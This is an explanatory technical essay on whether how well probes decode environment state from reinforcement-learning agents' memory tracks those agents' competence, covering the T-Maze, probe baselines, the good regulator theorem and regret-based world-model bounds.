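# How probe accuracy tracks agent competence across training, scale and seeds

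## What is being measured, and which claim is it meant to test?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives observations and a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that it earns more reward over time. The network is given no description of the environment. Researchers want to know whether it builds one anyway, and whether agents that perform better have better ones. These questions go back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. Researchers now measure how much reward an agent earns and how well a separate statistical model can recover the true condition of the environment from the numbers inside the same agent's network. If the two measurements rise and fall together, that looks like evidence that good control needs a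 good internal model, but the strength of the evidence depends on how each measurement was made.

### An agent in a corridor

The second measurement is most informative when the agent cannot observe everything it needs. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used a simple task called the T-Maze. The agent walks down a long corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down. Its first observation indicates which, and no later observation repeats this information. The reward is 4 for reaching the treasure, -0.1 for bumping into a wall, and 0 otherwise. To do well, the agent has to reach the crossroads and then turn according to an observation it received fifty steps earlier.

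The *environment state* is the true configuration, here the agent's position together with the side the treasure is on. A corridor of length 50 has 102 such states, leaving out the final ones. The *history* is the full record of observations and actions so far, and the *belief* is the probability distribution over environment states given that history. Without the sign, the belief would split evenly between up and down; with it, all the weight falls on one state. Lambrechts and his co-authors also ran a variant in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step, and there the belief spreads over several positions. Bayes' rule gives the update. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o′, the new belief is

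b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of that observation in s′. The belief preserves everything in the history that matters for acting well, so a perfect player could discard the history and keep only the belief.

An agent in training has no access to T or O. Its network carries information from past observations in a set of activations called the *memory vector*. At every step, a recurrent network computes a new memory vector from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. The belief update has the same structure, with the old belief in place of the old memory vector, which is why Lambrechts and colleagues looked for the belief in the memory vector. Training does not guarantee that the belief will be there. A network may produce the same memory vector after "up" and after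 "down", a fault known as *aliasing*, and it will then find the treasure at most half the time.

The *return* is the reward an agent collects in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less, and averaged over many episodes. In the T-Maze, where the discount is 0.98 per step, a reward of 4 that arrives after fifty steps adds about 1.46 to the return. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random initial weights and sampling in a training run. Runs that differ only in seed repeat the same experiment, but their results can be very different.

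### Reading the environment state with a probe

A *probe* is a small model that predicts the environment state from an agent's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure.

1. Freeze the agent's weights and let it act. At each step, record the memory vector next to the true environment state, which the experimenter can look up because the environment is a simulation.
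2. Divide the records into a training part and a test part, keeping every episode whole.
3. Fit the probe on the training part. A linear probe gives each possible state a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting picks the weights that make the true states most probable. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.
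4. Count how often the probe's top choice is correct on the test episodes.

Splitting the data by episode matters because every step of a corridor episode shares one sign, and neighbouring steps have nearly identical memory vectors. If step 20 went into training and step 21 into the test, the probe could score well by recognising the episode. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, followed this procedure with agents that steer a small machine through a sequence of symbols. One such machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even. The agent sees the symbols but never the machine's state. Allchin collected 60 to 150 fresh episodes at each of three lengths and used 70% of them to train the probe.

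Probe accuracy also depends on the choice of episodes. Allchin's main probe is *on-policy*, meaning it is trained and tested on situations the agent brings about. An *off-policy* probe uses a fixed source other than the agent, such as random play. If an agent never leaves the first few steps of the corridor, an on-policy probe has an easier task because it only has to handle those steps.

The score that comes out, *decodability*, means little as a bare percentage. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what a probe with no information would get. Suppose one environment state accounts for 60% of the test steps. A probe that ignores the activations and always names that state is right 60% of the time. If a real probe reaches 80%, its *probe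 gap* is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. *Recovery* rescales the gap by the room there was for improvement:

recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5.

A recovery of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reading. The same probe gap can correspond to different recoveries when the majority share changes. With three equally common states, an accuracy of 53% also gives a probe gap of 0.20, but the recovery is only 0.3. In Allchin's experiments, a perfect reading corresponds to a gap of about 0.46 on the odd-or-even task and about 0.60 on a task that counts in threes, so a gap of 0.30 is roughly two thirds of the maximum on the first task and half on the second. Comparisons between tasks should therefore use recovery. So should comparisons between checkpoints of one agent, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes which state is most common.

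An untrained network is a useful second baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and found that its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high score after training is not evidence of learning if the score was already high before it. In the corridor with random slips, probe accuracy also has a ceiling, because the history does not always determine where the agent is. When the belief gives the most likely state a probability of 0.7, no probe of any memory can be right more than 70% of the time, so a recovery below 1 may reflect the environment more than the agent. Belinkov describes further controls, including tests for probes that merely memorise their training data.

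Even when scored well, a linear probe measures how easily information can be extracted from a network, which is narrower than what the network knows. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah in time. Similarly, processing inside a network can't add information about its input, but it can make that information easier to extract. A rising score may therefore mean that the agent has begun to keep the sign in memory, or that it kept the sign all along and now stores it in a form that is easier to extract. A high score also doesn't show that the agent uses what the probe finds. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, since the experimenter fits the probe separately from the agent's own task.

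Mutual information is an alternative that measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form their relation takes. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated it between the memory vector and the belief by training another neural network to maximise a lower bound on it. In the deterministic corridor of length 50, the maximum is the entropy of the 102 equally frequent states, log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, and agents with optimal policies reached about 6.5. The measure also has a weakness. Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 concern position and only one concerns the sign, so a network that stored the position perfectly but nothing about the sign would score 5.67 and still have to guess at the crossroads.

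Researchers relate either measure to return using a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's measures this for the ranks of the values, so it shows how consistently one quantity rises with the other, even if the relationship is curved. The two can differ substantially on the same data. For the corridor of length 50, Lambrechts and his co-authors report a Pearson coefficient of 0.82 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.64.

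### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem supports the idea that control requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, objected to the common view that making a model was optional when designing a controller. They considered a system that produces events S, a regulator that produces events R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. For a thermostat, S is the fluctuation of the outside temperature, R is the heating or cooling, and Z is the room temperature. They defined successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of Z, which is its spread over different outcomes. A perfect regulator in this sense produces the same outcome every time, even if that outcome is undesirable. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

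The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system produces events R that are related to the events S by a mapping h from S to R, meaning it has one fixed response to each state of the system. To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a system state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common makes the distribution of Z more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the variation does no harm, but it adds needless complexity, so the regulator is not the simplest optimal one.

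Harwood gives an example with three equally likely system states. In one state, the regulator picks its response by tossing a coin. It therefore produces the usual outcome five times in six and a different one otherwise, which gives the outcome an entropy of 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the right fixed response reduces the entropy to zero.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses "model" in a weak sense. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system state directly, so a device that simply copied its input would count as a model. Harwood adds that in some set-ups the optimal regulator gives the same response whatever the system does. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates their result. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the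 result covers only regulators free of unnecessary complexity, a restriction Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the proof.

Wentworth's repair is closer to the T-Maze. In his version, the regulator receives information in two rounds and must carry something over from the first to the second while storing as little as possible. If the second round can present enough different decision problems, an optimal regulator has to store exactly its belief about the system. The T-Maze meets only some of these conditions. The sign arrives early and the decision comes late, but the decision is always between up and down, so the argument would require an optimal agent to remember the sign but not its whole belief. Virgo and colleagues instead prove that an observer can attribute a consistent set of beliefs to any system that keeps itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good conditions,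 though they allow that these beliefs may be trivial.

All of these results concern regulators that fully succeed. Conant and Ashby's proof selects a regulator from the class that reaches the minimum entropy and simplifies it. The coin-tossing regulator, with its 0.65 bits, lies outside that class, so we can conclude only that a better one exists. Being a model, in their sense, is also not a matter of degree. A regulator that gives a fixed but wrong response to each system state is as much a mapping from S to R as the best one is. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an agent at 80% of the best possible return to hold more of a model than an agent at 40%.

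### The graded regulator claim

Conant and Ashby wrote in their discussion that a model might have been "simply developed as the regulator was improved". This is stronger than what they proved, since their proof does not cover how a regulator changes as it improves. But the remark expresses the idea that probe experiments test, the *graded regulator claim*: the better an agent controls its environment, the more of the relevant environment state it must represent.

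The claim is limited to "relevant" features because no agent needs to track the colour of the corridor walls. The word "must" means that a good model is necessary for good control, but not that it is sufficient. An agent that knows where the treasure is and still walks into walls is therefore not a counterexample. A counterexample would be an agent that earns a high return on a task that needs the sign while nothing in its activations distinguishes "up" from "down". A correlation coefficient treats both cases as points far from the line, so a weak correlation does not necessarily count against the claim. A strong correlation can arise without any necessity if something else drives both probe accuracy and return. Theoretical work also covers agents that fall short of the optimum, notably *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which derives memory requirements from a limit on *regret*,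 the shortfall from the best achievable performance.

### Three ways to compare agents

Experimenters can compare better and worse agents in three ways. The first is to save copies of one network during training, called checkpoints, and test whether decodability rises with return. This follows a single agent, but return is not the only thing that changes during training. The second is to train networks of different sizes on the same task. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) did this by varying width and depth, with ten seeds at each setting, though its agents observed everything, and it extracted a model from their estimates of future reward instead of fitting a probe. The third is to change only the seed and compare runs that turned out well with runs that turned out badly, which keeps size and training time equal by design.

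The same data can give three different answers. Take four invented runs, two with a small network and two with a large one, with return expressed as a fraction of the best achievable:

| Run | Return, early | Return, late | Recovery, early | Recovery, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, seed 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Small network, seed 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Large network, seed 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
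| Large network, seed 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Return and recovery rise together within every run. The large networks finish with a higher average return than the small ones (0.85 against 0.65) but the same average recovery (0.65), so there is no relation between the two measures across sizes. Between seeds of the same size the relation is negative, since the run with the higher return has the lower recovery at both sizes. Pooling all eight points still gives a Pearson correlation of 0.94, almost entirely because every run started low on both measures and finished higher.

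Published figures are often pooled in this way. The coefficients that Lambrechts and colleagues report for the corridor combine measurements from across training and from five types of recurrent network, though an appendix lists each type separately. Averaging over seeds can also hide differences between agents. Allchin classifies tasks by recovery averaged over five seeds, with a cutoff of 0.5. An average of 0.4 could come from five agents that each hold part of the environment state, or from two that hold all of it and three that hold none.

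## What does theory say a partly competent agent must represent?

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem covers only perfect regulators, which trained agents rarely are. More recent results assume only that an agent's regret stays below a stated limit, and derive what the agent must represent. Lower regret gives a stronger conclusion, so these results are closer to the graded regulator claim than the 1970 theorem is.

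### Competence at long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal as part of their input and can see the whole environment state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. An agent qualifies if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

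A "world model" here means a table of transition probabilities. Each entry P is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each entry, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent goals that can be achieved in either of two ways. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup succeeds with probability 0.3. The robot can win by pressing button A and then making 50 attempts of which at most k succeed, or by pressing button B and then making 50 attempts of which more than k succeed. About 15 attempts will succeed, so a perfect agent presses B when k is below 15 and A when k is 15 or more. Dividing this switching point by the number of attempts gives the probability, 15/50 = 0.3. An agent with some regret may switch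 too early or too late, but far from 15 one option is so much more likely to win that choosing the other would exceed the permitted regret. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the button takes one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. The 2 and the n − 1 in the formula come from this conversion.

Even high regret loosens the bound only moderately. For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent, 0.10 for an agent with δ = 0.5, and 0.22 for an agent with δ = 0.9. An agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 1,001 gets the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 101, so depth matters at least as much as reliability. Richens and colleagues proved that at a depth of one, where the very next step must satisfy the goal, even an optimal policy puts no limit on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, and if all actions have the same effects, every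 action is equally good whatever the probabilities are.

The theorem leaves two gaps in predicting what a probe will find. First, it concerns how the environment changes, whereas the T-Maze probe decodes the environment's current state. An agent that sees everything observes that state directly, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. Second, their procedure reconstructs the model from the agent's choices under many different goals. The network as a whole must contain the information, but the proof doesn't require the activations at any one moment to contain all of it.

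Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random trajectories of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents at each length. At a goal depth of 50, the mean error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the shortest trajectories to 0.034 for the longest. Agents with more data also kept their average regret low at greater depths. The procedure worked even though the theorem gave no guarantee for any of these agents, since each failed completely at some goals.

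This is good evidence that the procedure works but weak evidence that competence requires a model. Richens and colleagues built each agent to plan with an explicit model estimated from its trajectory. More data made that model more accurate, which improved the agent's planning. The experiment therefore recovered a model that the agent had by design.

### From every goal to the average goal

Low regret on every goal is a very demanding condition. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent always makes the same choice given the same state and goal, and is less than optimal, then for any regret limit δ below 1 it exceeds the limit on some sufficiently deep goal. Such an agent therefore cannot meet the condition at unlimited depth, as it would have to for the error in Richens and colleagues' formula to fall to zero.

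Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time and prove an error of order 1/n + δ for those that pass. However, their test keeps a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so the low error among the transitions that pass is partly a result of selection. They draw no conclusion about the transitions that fail, because poor performance could come from a wrong model or from bad planning with a correct one. They also show that when an agent does badly on a whole set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

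Nayebi relaxes the condition by bounding the regret averaged over a set of test goals, and also allows agents that choose at random. The central step reduces each test to a bet on whether an event with probability p will happen. The *margin* m is the distance of p from one half. If the agent puts probability w on the worse bet, its regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If p = 0.75, the margin γ is 0.25. The better bet wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of 2/3, and one that bets wrongly a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.067. Nayebi gives the regret of always betting wrongly at margin γ as c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). On any bet with a margin of at least γ, the probability of betting wrongly, w, is at most the regret divided by c(γ). A wrong bet adds almost no regret when the odds are near 50:50, so low regret is little evidence of how the agent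 handles such bets.

Nayebi's first theorem applies this to the same kind of dilemma that Richens and colleagues used. Averaged over all transitions, the error of the extracted model is at most

t(γ)/√n + regret/c(γ) + a term of order 1/n, where t(γ) = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Here n counts attempts, so n = 100 corresponds to a depth of 201 in the earlier formula. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the two leading terms sum to about 0.25 (0.173 + 0.075) at n = 100 and about 0.09 (0.017 + 0.075) at n = 10,000. If the agent instead kept its regret below 0.05 on every goal, Richens and colleagues' formula with P = 0.5 would give 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.005 at n = 10,000.

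The 0.075 does not shrink as the goals involve more attempts. A larger γ can lower it towards 0.05 but no further, because an agent with an average regret of 0.05 may be completely wrong about one transition in twenty and right about the rest. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05, and a table filled with zeros would have a mean error of exactly 0.05. At that level of regret, Nayebi's guarantee for such an environment is therefore no better than the accuracy of a table of zeros.

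### Which histories an agent can afford to confuse

Nayebi's memory theorem is closer to the probe experiments because it covers agents that see only part of the environment state. It gives a lower bound on the regret caused by aliasing, which is when an agent has the same memory vector after two different histories. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, such as the middle of the T-Maze corridor after "up" and after "down", and a test event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent with the same memory vector after both must bet with the same probabilities in both cases. The correct bets are opposite, so its probabilities of betting wrongly on the two histories add up to 1, an average of one half. Each wrong bet adds at least c(γ) of regret, so the average regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2.

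An evaluation draws many pairs of histories and many tests. Let q be the share of draws in which the two memory vectors are identical and the test separates the histories by the required margin. Nayebi calls this the witnessed aliasing mass. Then

regret ≥ q × c(γ)/2.

Turned round, the inequality limits how much an agent of a given competence can confuse:

| Average regret | Largest possible q, γ = 0.25 | Largest possible q, γ close to 0.5 |
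|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the T-Maze, the sign reveals where the treasure is, so γ is close to 0.5 and c(γ) is close to 1. An agent that always forgets the sign has q = 1 and a regret of at least one half, as expected, since it has to guess at the crossroads.

This result comes closest of all these to proving the graded regulator claim, because the amount of harmful confusion it permits falls in proportion to regret. But the theorem only compares histories with the same last observation. In a wider corridor, an agent could walk along the upper wall after seeing "up" and along the lower wall after seeing "down". Its position would then indicate which sign it had seen, so it would not need to store the sign in memory.

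The theorem also doesn't require an agent to represent a full belief. Nayebi gives an example with two environments in which a hidden draw decides at the start whether every later observation will be 0 or 1. If the chance of 0 is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, the best bet on any event is the same in both, so an agent could bet perfectly by remembering only which outcome is more likely. A probe of its memory would then recover the most likely state but not the full belief.

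Recovering the probability itself requires a different test, in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and a lottery with known odds. Nayebi repeats this test with K different odds and bounds the mean squared error of the recovered probability by twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With K = 10 and an average regret of 0.05, the typical error can be as high as 0.32, which is a very loose bound. Reducing the regret to 0.005 lowers the bound to 0.11.

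### A fork with hidden controls

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a similar theorem for agents that face several versions of an environment, called domains, with no indication of which one they are in. Suppose that every near-optimal agent passes through a certain state, and that the good actions there in one domain are all bad in the other. An agent that is near-optimal in both domains must then arrive with different memory vectors. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The distance is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, where for each domain

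η = ε / (ρ × dᵗ × g).

Here ε is the agent's shortfall in discounted reward, ρ is the chance of reaching the shared state, d is the discount per step, t is the number of steps to get there, and g is the reward lost by a wrong action. If η is 0.1 in both domains, the distance must be at least 0.8. If the two values of η add up to 1 or more, the theorem sets no minimum distance.

Yamin and colleagues ran their experiment in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The agent observes its position and which end it must reach. In half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by pressing one and seeing where it moves. They trained six kinds of agent, with eight seeds each. One had no memory, and a "stacked" agent received its last three observations and the actions between them. Two were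 recurrent networks, and two "oracle" agents received a label showing which controls applied.

After training, they fitted a small network, the decoder, to predict the agent's next cell from its activations and its chosen action. The baseline was the error from always predicting the most common next cell. The share of the baseline error that the decoder removes is the same quantity as recovery.

| Agent | Success rate | Decoder error at the fork | Agent's own baseline | Recovery |
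|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Stacked | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Oracle, no memory | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, recurrent | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The baselines differ because the agents behave differently at the fork. On raw error, the agent without memory would tie with the second recurrent network and beat the stacked agent, even though the decoder learns nothing from the memoryless agent's activations. The memoryless agent's success rate is below the 0.50 it could get by always choosing the same arm, because it often runs out of time at the fork without choosing one.

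No agent in the table has both a high success rate and zero recovery. Otherwise, success and recovery are only weakly related. Among the agents with memory but no label, the most successful one has the lowest recovery. The recurrent oracle has full recovery but still fails about a fifth of the time. The Pearson correlation is 0.71 over all six rows but 0.28 without the first row. Most of the success rates have standard errors of around 0.1, so the order of the middle rows could easily change.

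Yamin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect whether the controls were swapped. On the first arrival at the fork, its accuracy was 0.48, no better than chance. On later visits, it was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the agents with memory and 0.50 for the agent without. The high accuracy shows that the memory vectors differ between normal and swapped controls, which is all the theorem requires, but it doesn't show that the probe would work in new situations. Movement in ForkWorld is deterministic, every episode starts in the same cell, and the agents always took their preferred action. The 200 episodes recorded for each combination of goal and controls should therefore be identical, so the probe would have been tested on the same memory vectors it was trained on.

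The experiment doesn't test the size of the bound either. The theorem defines an agent's shortfall relative to a policy that suits the domain from the start. In ForkWorld, the best policies pass through the fork once, when an agent without the label cannot know which controls apply, so no such agent can satisfy the theorem's condition. Successful agents without the label try a direction, observe the result and turn back if necessary. They lose little by doing this because the penalty per step is only 0.01.

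### An empty corner instead of a line

Nayebi's memory theorem and Yamin and colleagues' separation theorem both rule out high competence with low decodability, because a highly competent agent must represent the distinctions its task needs. Neither theorem rules out high decodability with low competence, where an agent represents the environment state well but acts badly. This combination is known as a *planning gap*, and the recurrent oracle in ForkWorld is a mild case.

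A one-sided bound of this kind is compatible with a positive, zero or negative correlation between competence and decodability. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, the bound is the diagonal, and agents are spread evenly over the permitted half of the square. The Pearson correlation is then 0.5, solely because the other half is empty. If instead every agent represents everything it needs and they differ only in how well they plan, decodability doesn't vary, so there is no correlation, yet every agent satisfies the bound. The correlation can also be negative if the weaker planners happen to represent more.

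A strong correlation can also occur when the bound is violated. A hundred runs could give a correlation of 0.9 even if one of them combined near-perfect control with no trace of the needed distinction. That run would contradict the bound but barely change the correlation. The lowest decodability found at each level of competence is therefore a better test of the theory than the slope of a line through all the points.

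A point in the forbidden corner would still need checking, because the theorems concern any difference between memory vectors and a linear probe finds only some differences. In ForkWorld, for example, the correct button at the fork depends on the goal and the controls together. "Up" is correct for the upper goal with normal controls and for the lower goal with swapped controls. A memory that recorded only the correct button would satisfy the theorem, since for either goal it differs between the two domains. But across both goals, "up" is correct in half of the normal episodes and half of the swapped ones, so a linear probe for the controls would be at chance even though the agent acted perfectly. Nayebi reaches a related result for agents that keep only the distinctions the tests require. Two such agents must have equivalent memories, but only up to a relabelling, and the result does not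 guarantee that a linear probe can read the labels.

The horizontal axis is also hard to match to experiments, because the theorems measure competence on specified test goals, while experimenters usually measure return. In the T-Maze the two measures nearly coincide, because almost all the reward depends on the sign. Suppose instead that the sign mattered in only one episode in ten. An agent that ignored it would guess right in half of those episodes and lose about 5% of the achievable return. It would have 95% competence and zero decodability without violating any theorem, because with q = 0.1 and c(γ) close to 1 the required regret is only 0.05. The size of the empty corner depends on how much of the return is tied to the distinction being probed, which researchers have to work out separately for each task. They also need to know the best achievable return, since they can't calculate regret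 from an agent's return alone.

### Other meanings of "model"

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, gives another graded link between regulation and modelling. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and a regulator is good if it makes the world's output easier to compress. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the shortest description of the output shrinks when the regulator is switched on. Ruffini measures the regulator's "model" of the world by M, the number of bits that knowing the regulator's program saves in describing the world's program. If shorter programs are assumed to be more probable in advance, each bit by which M falls short of Δ roughly halves the upper limit on the probability of that pair of programs.

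Better regulation thus makes a larger model more likely but does not require one. The result is hard to apply to trained agents because no algorithm can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary output, although compression software gives upper limits on its length. M also concerns the regulator's whole program, which a probe of its activations does not measure.

Virgo and colleagues treat an agent's model as depending partly on the observer. They start with a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment, for example all those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. An agent is a good regulator if some set R of joint states lies inside the good set and the system never leaves R once it is in it. Their theorem lets an observer use R to attribute consistent beliefs to the agent. In internal state x, the agent counts as believing that the environment is in one of the states that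 R pairs with x. The definition does not allow for degrees, so if the system eventually leaves the good set from every starting point, the agent is not a good regulator, however long the system stayed there, and the theorem does not apply.

They count both a doorstop and a detective as having a model. The doorstop is their trivial case. It has a single internal state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in R and will stay there. At the other extreme, the detective's internal state changes with every clue and narrows down the list of suspects.

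No probe result could refute or confirm this theorem, because its proof already covers every successful regulator, including a doorstop from which a probe can read nothing. A probe can, however, help show where a system falls between having a trivial model, like the doorstop's, and a detailed one, like the detective's. On-policy probing uses records that pair an internal state with an environment state. If the observer takes R to be the set of pairs that actually occur, the belief attributed to an internal state x is the list of environment states that occur with x. A sufficiently flexible probe can score perfectly if each list contains a single state, and the attributed model is trivial if all the lists are the same. But an observer may also choose a larger R and attribute vaguer beliefs to the same agent, and no measurement of its activations would show that choice to be wrong.

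## Does decodability rise with return as an agent trains?

The theorems of Nayebi and of Yamin and colleagues imply that a given level of control requires certain information, which must therefore be in the agent's activations by the time the agent earns the return that depends on it. The information may appear much earlier, if the agent learns to track something before it learns to act on it, and it may keep growing after return levels off. Training results would count against the graded regulator claim only if return rose before the information it depends on appeared.

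A correlation coefficient doesn't show whether the probe score or return levels off first. Suppose that, across fifty saved checkpoints, the probe score climbs steadily until the tenth and return climbs steadily until the thirtieth, and each then stays flat. The Pearson correlation between them is 0.73, and it would be the same if the two curves were swapped. Readers of training studies therefore need to look at the curves as well as the coefficients.

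### Five tasks and five kinds of memory

Lambrechts and colleagues tracked both return and information in five environments. Their agents learn a *Q-function*, which gives the highest discounted return an agent can expect after taking a given action, given its history so far. An agent with an accurate Q-function plays optimally by taking the action with the highest value. Training moves the network's estimate for one step towards the reward that followed plus the discounted best estimate for the next step. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 80% of the time and explores otherwise. In the T-Maze, half of the exploratory moves go right, which makes an untrained agent more likely to reach the treasure by chance.

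The networks differed in their recurrent *cell*, the formula that updates the memory vector. Lambrechts and colleagues compared five: the long short-term memory (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the minimal gated unit (MGU), the bistable recurrent cell (BRC) and a modified BRC called the nBRC. They ran four training sessions for each.

Three of the environments are T-Mazes, with corridors of length 50, length 100, and length 50 with random slips. The other two are versions of Mountain Hike, in which the agent crosses a square map from one corner to a summit near the opposite corner. Its moves are slightly noisy, and its only observation is a noisy reading of its altitude relative to the summit. The penalty for each step is larger at lower altitudes, so the best route is quick and keeps to the ridges. In the harder version, Varying Mountain Hike, the agent starts facing north, south,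 east or west without observing which, and has to work out its direction from the altitude readings.

Bayes' rule gives the exact belief in the T-Mazes. On the mountain, where positions are continuous, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of candidate positions. At each step the filter:

1. draws candidates from the current set, favouring those with higher weights;
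2. moves each one according to the agent's action, with random noise;
3. gives each a new weight according to how probable the observed altitude would be at that spot.

At intervals during training, they ran the current policy, paired 10,000 memory vectors with the corresponding beliefs, and estimated the mutual information. The estimator is a network that assigns a score T to any pair of memory vector and belief. It compares real pairs with pairs made by shuffling the beliefs, and training maximises

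(mean of T over real pairs) − log(mean of eᵀ over shuffled pairs).

If memory vectors and beliefs were unrelated, real and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution, and this quantity could not exceed zero for any T. Otherwise, its maximum over T approaches the mutual information from below.

| Environment | Pearson | Spearman | Ceiling (bits) | Highest estimate (bits) | Least information with the best returns (bits) |
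|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 6.67 | about 6.5 | 5 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 7.66 | about 7.0 | 5 |
| T-Maze, length 50, with slips | 0.55 | 0.64 | – | – | 4.5 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | – | – | – |

All ten coefficients are positive, and they stay positive within each type of cell. But the 0.82 in the short corridor is exceptional. A straight line accounts for 68% of the variation in return there and only 29% to 36% in the other four environments. On Mountain Hike, the Spearman coefficient is half the Pearson coefficient. The best policies there form a separate group with clearly more information on average, which is probably enough to produce a moderate Pearson coefficient even if information and return are only loosely related among the other policies. The relation is more regular on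 Varying Mountain Hike, where return rises sharply as information grows from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

Comparing cells at the same episode holds training time constant. In the corridor of length 50, the cells with higher returns at any given episode, such as the BRC and nBRC, also had more information about the belief, while the LSTM was lower on both. In the corridor of length 100, the MGU overtook the BRC in average return after about 2,000 episodes and also overtook it in information. If information accumulated with training regardless of return, cells with equal training would not rank similarly on both measures.

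One reason for caution is that Lambrechts and colleagues took these measurements on-policy, so poor performance can directly lower the measured information. For example, an agent that never gets past the first four cells of the corridor visits only eight environment states, so the information can't exceed 3 bits however good its memory is. This isn't the whole explanation, since the information also rose during training when measured on histories from random play.

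### Why five bits?

In both deterministic corridors, no network with less than 5 bits of information reached the highest return. This minimum looks like the floor that the theorems predict and is more relevant evidence for the graded regulator claim than the correlations are, but it is far more than the task requires. The observations distinguish the start, the corridor and the crossroads, so an agent can play perfectly by remembering the sign, walking right until it observes the crossroads, and turning. If all 102 states were equally frequent, a memory vector that held only the sign and the latest observation would carry about 1.3 bits, with 1 for the sign and 0.3 for the three kinds of place.

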